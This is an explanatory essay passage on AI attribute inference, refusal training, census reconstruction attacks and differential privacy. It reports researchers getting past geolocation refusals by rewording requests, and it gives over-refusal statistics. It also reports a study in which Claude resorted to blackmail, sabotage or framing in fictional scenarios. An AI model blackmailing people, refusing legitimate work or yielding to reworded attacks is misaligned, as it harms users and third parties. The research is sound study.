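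Wang and colleagues report that more than 94% of the refusals described in detail the clues to the location, such as the architecture or the vegetation, and left out only the final answer. The models also generated over 1,000 tokens of reasoning on average when they refused. Wang and colleagues conclude that training has taught the models to withhold the location without stopping them from working it out.

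How much such a refusal helps an attacker depends on the clues it gives. A remark that the plants look Mediterranean leaves several countries to search, while the name of a local bus company may narrow the search to one town. OpenAI may have encouraged this style of refusal. In September 2025 it announced that its models should move towards "safe completion", which means giving as helpful and transparent a reply as safety allows. For many topics this is better than a bare apology, but when a private fact can be inferred from the evidence, explaining that evidence can give away most of the answer.

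Wang and colleagues then tried to get past the refusals with three ways of presenting the task, and they report that these could raise the response rate of both models to 100%. In their main experiments, which used everyday photographs of private spaces with people in view, GPT-5 gave a location for 91% of the photographs and Claude Opus 4.5 for 83%, so some refusals remained. The paper also proposes a rival defence, which alters photographs before people post them, so the researchers had a reason to look hard for weaknesses in refusals.

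In the same experiments, the researchers gave the standard question to three other commercial models, without trying to get past refusals. The table gives accuracy as a share of all the photographs, including those for which the model gave no location.

| Model | Special wording to avoid refusals | Gave a location | Within 1 km | Within 25 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | 91% | 19% | 59% |
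| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 83% | 19% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 100% | 18% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 90% | 17% | 51% |
| Qwen3-VL Plus | No | 98% | 7% | 30% |

A new model with better refusals offers little protection while a more compliant one is still available. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every time and was about as accurate as the two models that sometimes refused, so an attacker could have used it to avoid refusals with little loss of accuracy. OpenAI's own GPT-4.1 would have served nearly as well, since it gave a location for 90% of the photographs. In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT but announced no change to the API that programmers use.

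These results are less alarming for home addresses than for home towns. Even the best models came within a kilometre of the true location for only about a fifth of the photographs, and in a city, a circle of that radius can hold thousands of homes. But many people post more than one photograph, and an attacker who already knows someone's neighbourhood has a much smaller area to check by hand.

More reasoning didn't make the refusals firmer. On a subset of photographs chosen because they were especially vulnerable, GPT-5 with the special wording gave a location 80% of the time at low reasoning effort, 90% at medium and 100% at high. The model seems to have used the extra reasoning to find the location rather than to recognise what the request was for.

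Refusals of other kinds of harmful request have the same weakness. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse, and Tömekçe and colleagues cite earlier studies in which both people and automated programs found jailbreaks for such requests. Developers can train against the jailbreaks they discover, but Wang and colleagues expect attackers to respond by refining their wording. Attackers also have the advantage that they can test new wording on the model in private.

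### What carries over from photographs to text

The basic finding should carry over from photographs to text. Developers use the same sort of training to make a model decline questions about either, and in both cases the model still has the knowledge it needs to answer. There is no obvious reason to expect refusals to be less sensitive to wording when the evidence is text.

The refusal rates for photographs probably don't carry over to text. Wang and colleagues describe refusals of location requests as a defence that the major companies deliberately introduced for photographs. GPT-5 refused many questions about photographs but can have refused very few of Du and colleagues' questions about text. The prompts were different, so the comparison is loose, but it is consistent with the lack of any example of text inference under OpenAI's privacy rule. Claude's 29% is not a reliable estimate of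 how often it would tell a stranger where the writer of a comment lives.

Text inference is also harder to recognise than photo geolocation. A request for a photograph's coordinates has a distinctive form, so a developer can collect examples and train on them. But inferences about a writer are part of ordinary work with text. A user who wants help answering an angry customer may benefit from a guess that the customer is elderly, and a good summary of a letter may mention that its author seems to be a nurse. Training a model to avoid every such remark would make it refuse many legitimate requests.

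Refusals that describe the clues may be worse for text than for images. A written description of a roof style or tree species may not help an attacker much, because recognising either takes some knowledge, but a phrase is much easier to look up. If a model refused to name the commuter's city but identified "hook turn" as a revealing expression, an attacker could find Melbourne with a search engine in a few seconds, without a jailbreak. (Deliberately asking for the clues first and then looking up the place would be request splitting.)

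Attackers also have better alternatives to a refusing model for text than for photographs. Wang and colleagues left open-weight models out of their study because they judged that none could yet locate users' photographs precisely. If they are right, a few companies could make locating photographs considerably harder by having their models refuse consistently. Those companies could not do the same for text, because an attacker can run Llama 3 without any company's permission, and it came within about seven points of GPT-5 in Du and colleagues' test on real academics and students.

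## Can models be trained to refuse better?

Models rarely refused to infer private facts from text in 2023, partly because developers hadn't trained them to refuse, so the low refusal rates don't show how much a serious attempt could achieve. Experiments on related privacy tasks suggest it could achieve a fair amount. Small open-weight models have learned from modest datasets to leave out details a task doesn't need, and the strongest models already almost never reveal a secret when someone tells them what it is.

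Refusals can be worth having even if they don't stop every attacker. Some people who would misuse a chatbot presumably act on impulse and won't look for a way round a refusal. Refusals also make misuse easier for the company hosting the model to notice, since an account that asks for a stranger's address in six different wordings stands out more than one that gets an answer the first time. After training, refusing adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model.

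The main objection to refusal training is that it can make a model less helpful to honest users. A model could reduce this problem by adjusting how much it discloses instead of either answering fully or refusing.

### Fitting the answer to the setting

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, judges a disclosure by whether it suits the setting, including who receives the information and for what purpose. Patients expect their doctor to pass a diagnosis to a specialist but not to their employer. Likewise, another forum user does nothing wrong by recognising the hook turn and suggesting a quicker route through Melbourne, but it would be wrong to tell the commuter's violent former partner the city. A model that followed the theory would name the city in some settings, only the country in others, and nothing in a few, instead of treating "home city" as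 a forbidden category.

In *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of grading on photographs. People had judged how precisely a model should state the location of each of 1,198 images: not even the country, the country or city, or the exact place. For example, a model may name the exact location of a famous landmark but usually not of a private home. In one comparison, the researchers fine-tuned four small open-weight models on 605 example answers at the appropriate level. For 243 held-out images, the table shows the percentage of answers that disclosed too much or too little.

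| Model | Too much, before | Too much, after | Too little, before | Too little, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 43.6 | 13.2 | 9.1 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 40.7 | 12.3 | 20.6 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 23.0 | 19.3 | 37.0 | 29.2 |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 26.2 | 28.0 | 40.8 | 23.5 |

After training, Qwen3.5-4B was much less likely to disclose too much but considerably more likely to withhold too much. Its total error rate still fell from 52.7% to 35.8%, so the training did more than make it cautious. Results from the other models suggest that extra withholding isn't inevitable. The two that had mostly disclosed too much began to disclose less, and the two that had mostly disclosed too little began to disclose more.

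Chen and colleagues also checked whether the models had the information they needed to choose the right level. They trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict the right level from a model's internal activity just before it began its answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe identified the right level for 57.6% of images, while the model's own answers were right for 47.3%. The gap was larger for the other three models.

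This is encouraging for refusal training because it suggests that developers don't have to teach models about privacy from scratch. Part of the failure is that the model doesn't fully use the information it already encodes about an image when it writes its answer. But the probe had an advantage because it was trained on the human judgements and the model was not. The probe's accuracy was also modest, given that always choosing the most cautious level would have been right for 40% of the test images.

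The researchers' own method works without retraining the model. It uses the probe's signal to read the appropriate level, then shifts the model's internal activity towards more or less detail. On Qwen3.5-4B, this cut excessive disclosure to 30.7%, with excessive withholding at 10.8%, a less severe trade-off than with fine-tuning. When the researchers supplied the correct level directly, the model still disclosed too much 25.7% of the time, so choosing the right level and keeping to it are evidently separate problems.

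In this scheme, the appropriate level depends on the photograph, not on how the user words the question. If a model learned that rule thoroughly, rewording the request wouldn't help an attacker, which would fix the weakness that Tömekçe and colleagues exposed in GPT-4V. But Chen and colleagues compared the methods using a shared prompt, so their scores don't show whether rewording would weaken the trained restraint.

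The rule is also harder to apply to text than to photographs. A bedroom is recognizable in a photograph, but the wording of a comment pasted into a chatbot may not show whether it came from a travel forum or a support group for people who have left abusive partners.

### Guarding a secret and declining to deduce one

Models score highest on privacy tests when they are told exactly what to protect. *POLAR-Bench* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave models the role of a personal assistant, with a private document, a task such as booking a medical appointment, and a policy on what they could reveal. A second model played an outside party and tried to extract the protected facts by asking directly, posing as someone entitled to them, or narrowing down the answer over several turns. Across 7,852 cases in ten fields, frontier models withheld over 99% of the protected facts, while the weakest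 small models leaked over half.

Some mid-range models protected private facts by withholding too much. Llama 3.3 70B withheld 98% of the protected facts but shared only 75% of the facts the other party needed. The best models did well on both measures. Across 20 models, privacy scores rose with scores on a difficult science test (a correlation of 0.75). Models may therefore get better at withholding only protected facts as they become more capable, but the correlation may instead arise because the companies that build the strongest models train them more carefully.

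Declining to deduce a fact is harder. In *POLAR-Bench* the policy describes what to protect, so the model can check a draft reply against it. The model has no such policy for the commuter's comment, so it has to work out that the comment points to Melbourne before it can recognise Melbourne as the thing to withhold. It also has to withhold it from the user, whose instructions it normally follows, to protect a commuter who isn't part of the conversation.

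Refusing also protects less when the user already has the text. The outside party in *POLAR-Bench* has never seen the document, so a fact that the assistant withholds stays secret. Someone who has the commuter's comment has all the evidence, so a refusal withholds only the interpretation, which another model will provide. The 99% figure is also a little high as a guide to inference. The scoring counts a fact as leaked only if it appears in the transcript, so a reply that hinted at the answer could pass.

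The same difference limits what can be learned from attempts to train contextual integrity directly. *It Takes Two* (2026) defines the ideal with a short equation. For a task *T*, let *A* be the information the model should use and *D* the information it should keep out of its answer. The model *π* behaves ideally if it completes the task and

*π*(· | *A*, *D*, *T*) = *π*(· | *A*, *T*),

which means that every possible answer is exactly as likely with *D* present as it would be if *D* were missing.

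To approach this ideal, the researchers have a model explain why each item in a set of examples should or should not appear in the answer. They then make two teachers from the same model, one given the reasons for including items and the other given the reasons for leaving items out, and train the model to match both. Qwen2.5-7B's score for leaving out unneeded private details rose from 35.3% to 83.6%, while its score for including the needed ones fell from 68.2% to 62.2%. Llama 3.1 8B improved on both scores. Gains were smaller on an unfamiliar test called PrivacyLens, where Qwen2.5-7B's leakage fell from 46.9% to 36.3%. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) also reports substantially less improper disclosure on PrivacyLens after training on only about 700 synthetic examples.

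The equation works when *D* is a separate item, such as a diagnosis in a medical file. In attribute inference, however, the model deduces the private fact from *A*. If *A* is the comment about the hook turn and *D* is the fact that its writer lives in Melbourne, the model can deduce *D* again after *D* is removed, so it could satisfy the equation perfectly and still answer "Melbourne".

Training can do more when the secret is in the model itself. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) studied models that a company has fine-tuned on confidential records. An outsider can ask such a model for many sample conversations and count how many involve women to estimate the share of women in the records. The defence trains the model to generate conversations with a decoy proportion of women, such as 50%.

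On a medical dataset, the outsider's average error without the defence was 3.5 percentage points. One form of preference training raised it to 17.4 points and hardly changed the quality of the model's medical answers. Always guessing 50% would have given an error of 13.0 points. A subtler attack based on word frequencies still did better than that constant guess, and some revealing patterns survived, such as the link between the word "her" and the true proportion. This is still a considerable success for behavioural training, but it depends on the outsider having no other source of information. Someone who doubts a model's answer about the commuter, by contrast, can give the same comment to a different model.

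### Rewriting instead of refusing

A model can edit a private inference out of an otherwise legitimate answer and keep the rest. *Beyond Refusal* (Suleymanov, Rajabov and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 13 models. One copy of a model drafts an answer, another marks sensitive passages, and a third rewrites them, for up to three rounds.

On average, the share of answers with sensitive content fell from 78% to 51%, and the usefulness score fell from 6.04 to 5.45 out of 10. Most of the drop in sensitive content came from the safety instructions for the first draft, which alone lowered the share to 55% and the usefulness score to 5.55. Editing lowered the share by another four percentage points, and the full loop takes two to four times the usual computation.

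GPT-5 tended to replace a sensitive claim with an explanation, so its answers grew longer and remained useful. Smaller models mostly deleted the claim, and the average answer from Llama 3.3 70B shrank from 1,479 characters to 394. The effect of letting a model reason before it answered depended on whether the defence was in place. On Qwen3-8B, reasoning raised the share of sensitive answers from 74% to 84% without the defence but lowered it from 47% to 42% with it.

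These results are only loosely about privacy, because the questions come from fact-checking sources and the score counts damaging claims about people and dangerous falsehoods as well as personal attributes. Rewriting also helps little when the private fact is the whole answer. If the user asks only where the commuter lives, removing the city from the answer amounts to refusing.

### Honest requests and the cost of refusing them

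Better judgement about settings doesn't help if the model can't tell what the setting is. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses a test of re-identification to show how closely honest and harmful requests can resemble each other. Each case has two small tables of records, one anonymous and one with customer numbers or similar labels, and exactly one person appears in both. The researchers kept the tables the same and changed the request. In one version, the user wants to know whether customers who write reviews spend more. In another, the user is checking for fraud and asks whether any anonymous reviewer is also a known customer. In the last, the user suspects a particular customer of posting fake reviews and asks the model to find that customer's anonymous record.

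A shop has good reason to make all three requests, but someone trying to identify an anonymous critic could make the last one in the same words.

Without any special instructions, a Claude 4.5 model linked the right records in 98% of cases when the user named a target, and GPT-5 did so in 85%. The Claude model also linked them in 77% of cases when the user asked only for an ordinary analysis. Ko and colleagues then added a system prompt (a standing instruction from whoever deploys the model) that told the model to protect privacy. The table gives the results for requests with a named target.

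| Model | Links, before | Links, after | Usefulness, before | Usefulness, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 98% | 3% | 99% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 2% | 87% | 82% |

Both models almost stopped linking people, but the Claude model also stopped doing much of the legitimate work. Since GPT-5 gave the same protection at a much lower cost, a good part of over-refusal seems to come from how a developer has trained a model. (This was an instruction rather than further training, so it shows what the models could already do when told.)

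GPT-5's 82% usefulness score makes the result look somewhat better than it is. The score must give credit for other parts of the task, because a model that finds almost none of the matches can't have given a fraud investigator the match they needed. When an honest user wants the inference itself, a model that withholds it from attackers also withholds it from that user.

Over-refusal can also affect far more people than correct refusals do. If one in a thousand requests to profile a writer came from a stalker, a model that refused 90% of stalkers and 5% of everyone else would turn away about 55 honest users for every stalker it stopped. That could still be the right choice if the stalkers were dangerous and the honest users were merely inconvenienced. But the historian and the moderator would have a reason to switch to a more permissive model.

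### When training carries over to new situations

Refusal training has to generalise to requests it didn't include, and the most detailed evidence on when training generalises comes from a different kind of misbehaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional scenarios in which Claude could pursue a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Training the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which it behaved well reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the training examples also had the model explain its values and reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

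A dataset about one twenty-eighth the size produced the same improvement, even though its situations were quite different. In it, users faced ethical dilemmas and the model gave them careful advice. The model trained on it also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on scenarios close to the test had raised the test score without improving results on held-out audits. Kutasov and colleagues point out that training so close to the test is risky because it hides a problem from the people looking for it.

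A developer could easily make the same mistake with privacy by training a model on thousands of examples of declining to say where a forum user lives. The model might then score very well on Staab and colleagues' questions but have little protection against a request to write a short biography of the same user. Explaining why a disclosure would be improper should work better, and *It Takes Two* supports this. Qwen3-4B included and left out the right information in 57.3% of its answers when the teachers were given reasons, but in only 45.2% when they were given bare lists of what to include and leave out. Earlier training also matters. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that identical fine-tuning can lead models to adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had trained on first.

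The comparison is limited. Blackmail is wrong whoever asks for it, so a model that understands why can apply the same reasons to a new case. But whether the model should tell someone where a commuter lives depends on who is asking, and the model can't determine that through ethical reasoning.

Training in ordinary conversation may also fail to carry over when a model uses tools, such as email or a database. Kutasov and colleagues attribute much of Claude's earlier misbehaviour to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat. Adding descriptions of tools to the training helped, even though the model never needed to use them. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models also refused fewer requests to disclose a third party's confidential information when the requests ran through tools, though the size of the drop varied from model to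 model. This gap is serious because the cheapest way to profile thousands of people is to have a model with tools do the searching.

Later training can undo privacy norms even when nobody intends it to. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on 3,000 examples of an office assistant that used whatever information it could reach without asking first. None of the examples violated anyone's privacy, but the models' accuracy at judging what to disclose on PrivacyLens fell by an average of 70% relative to its starting level. Models trained on matching examples in which the assistant asked permission lost less than 1.5%.

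Customising two OpenAI models with real customer-support conversations did less damage, lowering their accuracy by 17% and 19%. Their scores on a standard test of refusing harmful tasks changed by at most 2%, so a company that customised a model this way and reran only its usual safety tests would not notice the drop in accuracy.

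## How do harmless statistics expose individuals?

Statistical agencies knew long before chatbots existed that harmless facts can together reveal a private one. Suppose four colleagues earn 30, 40, 50 and 80 thousand pounds. Their employer keeps the salaries secret and publishes only the total for each possible group of three: 120, 150, 160 and 170 thousand. A reader learns from the total of 150 thousand that three people earn 50 thousand on average, which seems harmless.

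The four totals add up to 600. Each salary is in three of them, so dividing by three gives 200, the total for all four colleagues. Subtracting the first group's 120 from 200 leaves 80, the salary of the person missing from that group. Subtracting the other three totals from 200 leaves 50, 40 and 30. Anyone who knows who was in each group can therefore work out what everyone earns.

Small errors in the totals wouldn't protect the salaries much. If each total were off by up to 3, the same calculation would still give every salary to within 5. Publishing fewer totals would protect them more, because a reader with only two or three would have more unknowns than equations.

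Reconstruction means recovering individual records by combining many published aggregates. Preventing it is one aim of disclosure control, the methods statistical agencies use to publish figures without exposing individuals.

### How much error would protect people?

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim answered this question for a simple kind of database in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (2003). Their database holds *n* secret bits, one per person, such as a 1 for everyone with a certain disease and a 0 for everyone else. A user can choose any subset of the people and ask how many of them have a 1. The database may distort its answers in any way, as long as no answer is off by more than *E*.

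They proved that if *E* grows more slowly than √*n*, then for large enough *n* an attacker can recover all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the bits, with a negligible chance of failure. The attack takes roughly *n*(log *n*)² queries about randomly chosen subsets and a feasible amount of computing.

The attacker looks for any list of values whose subset totals all lie within *E* of the answers received. At least one exists, because the true database is such a list. To make the search fast, the attacker allows fractions between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program (a standard kind of optimisation problem), and then rounds each value to 0 or 1.

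The proof has to show that no badly wrong list can pass this test. Suppose there are 10,000 people, the answers are off by at most 3, and a candidate list is wrong about 1,000 people. A random subset includes about half of those 1,000. Some mistakes raise the candidate's total and others lower it, but they rarely cancel exactly. The candidate's total typically differs from the true one by about 16, which is half the square root of 1,000.

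A difference of more than 6 rules the candidate out, since the candidate's total and the true total can't then both be within 3 of the answer. This happens for about two random subsets in three. The candidate's chance of surviving 20,000 queries is therefore about one in 3 to the power of 20,000. There are only 2 to the power of 10,000 possible databases, so the queries almost certainly eliminate every candidate that is this wrong. (The full proof uses more queries because it also has to eliminate lists with fractions.)

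The √*n* threshold is a problem for anyone who wants useful statistics. If each of *n* people has an even chance of having the disease, the number of cases varies by about half of √*n* by chance. A researcher would like the errors introduced to protect privacy to be much smaller than this variation, but the theorem shows that errors that small don't protect the people in the database if it answers enough questions.

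An attacker with unlimited computing power can overcome much larger errors by asking about all 2ⁿ subsets and choosing any database that fits every answer to within *E*. The people whose true bit is 0 have a true total of 0, so the answer for that group is at most *E*, and the database the attacker chose has at most 2*E* ones there. By the same reasoning, it has at most 2*E* mistakes among the people whose true bit is 1, so at most 4*E* in all. In a database of a million people, this attacker would still get 99% of the bits right with an error of up to 2,500 in every answer, which is well above √*n*.

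Nobody could ask that many questions, and less error is needed to protect the data when an attacker can ask fewer. For a database of random bits, Dinur and Nissim showed that errors of roughly √*T* are enough against an attacker who can ask only *T* questions.

Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth wrote in their 2014 textbook on differential privacy, quoted in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, that "overly accurate answers to too many questions" inevitably destroy privacy. To protect privacy, an agency can therefore give less accurate answers or fewer of them, though refusing only the dangerous questions creates its own problems.

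### Rebuilding the 2010 census from its own tables

The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from its 2010 census of 308.7 million people. Many of these statistics describe individual census blocks, the smallest areas the Bureau uses, and some blocks have only one resident.

The Bureau protected individual records more carefully than tables. Before compiling either, it swapped the records of some households with those of similar households elsewhere. It released only a 10% sample of individual records, and identified no area in them with fewer than 100,000 people. It published tables for each block without these extra protections because it assumed that combining people's data would hide individuals.

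Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. All of them worked for the Bureau or its contractors during the research. They used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to reconstruct each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (recorded as Hispanic or not).

In the smallest blocks, anyone could combine the tables by hand to work out a resident's race, sex, age range and ethnicity. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. One table gives that person's race as White, another shows a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that he was not Hispanic.

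For larger blocks, the researchers treated every published count as an equation. If a table lists two women aged 70 to 74, exactly two of the unknown records must fit that description. The researchers gave the equations to commercial optimisation software and took the first complete set of records that satisfied them all. The block tables already give the number of males and females in each of 38 age bands, so the software only had to work out race, ethnicity and exact age within a band.

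In one Alabama block with 16 residents, only one set of records fits the Census Bureau's tables, ignoring exact ages within each age band. Those records include only one man aged 67 to 69. He is White and not Hispanic, while 12 of the residents are Black. Someone who knows that a neighbour on the block is a 68-year-old man can learn the race and ethnicity on his record from the tables, unless the Bureau swapped his household with another.

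The researchers checked how unusual this block was without using confidential data. For each block, they calculated the largest share of records that could differ between two solutions. In 70% of inhabited blocks, with 97 million residents, that share was zero, so the reconstruction had to match exactly the records the Bureau used to make the tables. Nationwide, at most 20.1% of records could differ.

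In an earlier version of the calculation, which left out two of the 34 tables, 83 million people lived in blocks with only one solution. Adding those two tables, which were about race, exposed another 14 million people. Both were ordinary summaries, and neither would have looked dangerous to someone reviewing it alone.

The researchers then compared the reconstruction with the confidential census responses from before the swapping. When age was grouped into bands, 91.9% of the reconstructed records matched a real person in the same block on every characteristic, compared with 46.6% when exact age was used. The second figure is lower mostly because the tables lacked detail, so the software often had to choose an age within a five-year band.

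### Putting names to the records

Reconstructed records have no names, so to re-identify people, the researchers matched the records by block, sex and age to lists of named people. They then took each matched person's race and ethnicity, which the lists did not contain, from the reconstructed record. They counted a re-identification as correct only if the confidential census listed that person in that block with all the same characteristics.

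They did this with two lists. The first combined data the Bureau bought from four commercial suppliers between 2009 and 2011. Only 37% of its records agreed with the census on the person's block, sex and age band. It produced 166.1 million links, of which 68.5 million, or 41.2%, were correct. The second list came from the census itself and represented the data that an attacker with excellent information, such as a government or a large company, might have. It produced 267.8 million links, of which 77.9% were correct.

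These totals are large, but a correct link doesn't necessarily reveal anything that the attacker couldn't have guessed.

### How much of the match was luck?

According to *Equitable differential privacy*, the Census Bureau first ran the reconstruction attack in 2018 and matched 46.48% of the population exactly, or 70.98% if age could be off by a year. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) argued in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* that most of the matches in the Bureau's early results would have happened by chance. The Bureau had not reported how well random guessing would have done.

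Ruggles and Van Riper simulated 10,000 blocks of realistic sizes and filled them with people of random age and sex. They then drew a new age and sex for each block and found that someone there matched 52.6% of the time. Most blocks have little racial variety, so assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block would be right 77.8% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's 46.48%.

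They also pointed out that the Bureau's match rate was highest in large blocks, where chance matches are most common. In a block of 250 people, a random age and sex will match someone about three-quarters of the time. If the tables were exposing individuals, small blocks should have been the most vulnerable.

This argument depends partly on how to count matches. In the simulation, one real woman of 34 could match any number of invented ones. Abowd and colleagues let each real record match only once and say that allowing repeat matches inflates the chance rate. Their figures also show that the poor results for small blocks came mostly from guessing the wrong age within the right band. In blocks with fewer than ten people, 74.0% of the reconstructed records matched with age in bands, but only 30.0% matched with exact age.

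The criticism is stronger when applied to re-identification. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* argues that guessing that everyone belongs to their block's majority race is not an attack, because the census exists partly to tell people an area's racial make-up. Abowd and colleagues tested this kind of guessing, and it did about as well as their reconstruction for the population as a whole, and slightly better with the commercial list.

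They reply that the average hides the people at risk. In the 2020 census, 96.7% of the residents of Lincoln County, West Virginia, gave their race as White alone. Anyone can guess that a particular resident is White, and the guess would be just as good if that resident had never filled in the census form, so publishing the county's figures does not breach that resident's confidentiality. A breach occurs when an attacker learns something about a person that they could not have learned without that person's record.

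The people most exposed to such a breach differ from most of their neighbours in race or ethnicity, and no one else in their block shares their sex and age band. If one of them had not answered the census, its tables would contain no record of that person for an attacker to link. About 3.4 million such people lived in blocks where the reconstruction had only one solution. The table compares the percentage of correct links for this group with the percentage for everyone.

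| Method | Everyone, commercial list | Everyone, excellent list | Most exposed, commercial list | Most exposed, excellent list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 41.2 | 77.9 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| Guessing the commonest race and ethnicity in the block | 45.9 | 76.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Guessing in proportion to the block's population | 39.9 | 66.3 | 20.9 | 20.2 |

Guessing the most common answer was bound to fail for people selected for having a different one. Guessing each answer in proportion to how common it is makes a fairer comparison, but it was right only about 20% of the time, and chance can't explain the gap between that and 95%.

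The 95% applies only to people for whom the attacker found a link. With the excellent list, the attacker found links for 2.4 million of the 3.4 million, because swapping had hidden the rest. With the commercial list, the attacker correctly inferred the race and ethnicity of 560,000 people, or about one American in 550. The researchers also used the confidential records to identify people who differed from their neighbours. An outsider would have to rely on the reconstructed records, some of which belong to households swapped in from elsewhere, and might therefore be less accurate.

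Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, raised a different objection, that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and the Bureau had reported only one. But the number of solutions is a poor measure of safety. If twenty blocks each have two solutions that differ by a single pair of residents, there are over a million combinations, yet nearly all the records are the same in every one. The calculation of how far two solutions can differ addresses this directly. For 97 million people, the solutions can differ only in exact age within a band.

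Critics can still question how much harm the attack would do. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of privacy in the US census, finds no documented case of an outsider using census data to reveal an identified person's responses, though a competent attacker might not publicise one. Ruggles and Van Riper add that the census asks about only a few basic characteristics, which are often easier to find in voter registration or property records. Abowd and colleagues reply that they used race and ethnicity only as an example, and that other tables could reveal that a couple is in a same-sex marriage, that a child is adopted, or that a household has more people than its lease allows. This seems likely given how the method works, but they did not test it.

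The dispute makes the Bureau's early headline figure seem much less impressive, since guessing would have produced a large part of it. But the claim that totals protect individuals is also wrong. The census tables protected people who resembled their neighbours, who had the least to lose from exposure, but gave much less protection to those who stood out.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical version of the test that compares what an attacker learns with and without someone's record. It guarantees that published results barely depend on whether any one person's record was included. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced it in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006), three years after Dinur and Nissim's theorem.

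Let *D* and *D′* be two databases that differ in one person's record, and let *M* be a randomised method for producing statistics. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

When ε is 0.1, exp(ε) is about 1.11, so one person's record can make any result at most 11% more likely. An attacker who starts out 50% confident that the data contain your record can become at most 52.5% confident. When ε is 1, the limit is 73%. These limits hold whatever else the attacker knows and however much computing power they have, but they don't cover facts that the attacker could infer about you from everyone else's data.

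For a simple count, an agency can meet the definition by adding random noise *x* with a probability proportional to exp(−ε|*x*|). One person can change the true count by at most 1, which shifts the probability curve by the same amount and changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most exp(ε). The average size of the error is 1/ε, or 2 when ε is 0.5. An error of 2 hardly matters in a city of 100,000 but is serious in a block of eight people.

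Salary totals need more noise because one person can change them by more. If the employer caps salaries at 100 for the calculation, a single total with an ε of 1 has an average error of 100. For a group of three colleagues, the noise needed to hide one salary would make the total useless. For 10,000 people earning 50 on average, the error would be 0.02% of the total.

Each additional answer weakens the guarantee, because the values of ε add up. To answer 100 counting questions with a total ε of 1, an agency could give each question an ε of 0.01, which means an average error of 100 in each answer. With more careful accounting and a slightly weaker guarantee, the error needs to grow only with about the square root of the number of questions. Answering about *n* questions then requires an error of around √*n*, and Dinur and Nissim's attack succeeds when the error is below that level.

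The agency therefore has to choose a total value of ε, often called a privacy budget, and decide how to divide it among the statistics it wants to publish. The mathematics doesn't determine what the total should be.

### What it cost in the 2020 census

The Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census, using a method called TopDown. The method adds noise to counts at each geographic level, from the nation down to the block, and then adjusts them so that they are non-negative whole numbers and the counts for small areas add up to those for larger ones. State population totals stayed exact, but the census history criticizes the method for adding random error to every population count below state level.

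In June 2021 the Bureau announced an ε of 17.14 for the redistricting data on people, under a version of the definition that allows a tiny probability of exceeding the limit. This formal guarantee is very weak because the Bureau gave up most of the privacy protection to make the data more accurate. Since exp(17.14) is about 28 million, a result could in the worst case be 28 million times as likely with one person's record as without it.

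Attacking the system provides better evidence that it protected people. Abowd and colleagues applied the 2020 system to the 2010 responses and repeated their reconstruction. They also repeated it after swapping 5% or 50% of households. The table gives the percentage of correct links for the most exposed people, using the excellent list. It also gives the percentage of reconstructed records that matched a real person in the same block, with age in bands.

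| Protection | Correct links, most exposed people | Matching records, all blocks | Matching records, blocks with 1–9 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 system | 95.2 | 91.9 | 74.0 |
| 5% of households swapped | 97.4 | 91.1 | 94.9 |
| 50% of households swapped | 77.9 | 62.6 | 53.0 |
| 2020 system | 21.8 | 36.6 | 8.0 |

Under the 2020 system, an attacker did hardly better than someone guessing in proportion to the block's population. When each real record is counted only once, swapping half the households reduces the match rate by almost a third. This counters a point made by Ruggles and Van Riper, who took the very small reduction from extreme swapping in an earlier experiment as a sign that most matches were luck.

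The last column shows that in the smallest blocks, only 8% of the records behind the 2020-style tables correspond to a real resident. This protects residents' privacy, but it leaves researchers who study individual blocks working largely with noise. In blocks with at least 1,000 people, 76.0% of the reconstructed records still match. Redistricting is affected less than the block figures suggest because a voting district combines many blocks, and errors in different blocks partly cancel.

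Ruggles and Van Riper expected the noise to make census data significantly less useful for social, economic and health research. Abowd and colleagues consider the data accurate enough for their intended uses, chiefly drawing voting districts. Both can be right, since a health researcher may need reliable figures for a small group in a small area, where the noise distorts the data most. Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Muralidhar et al., Kenny et al., and Hotz et al*, credit outside researchers with prompting "tangible and notable improvements" to the system.

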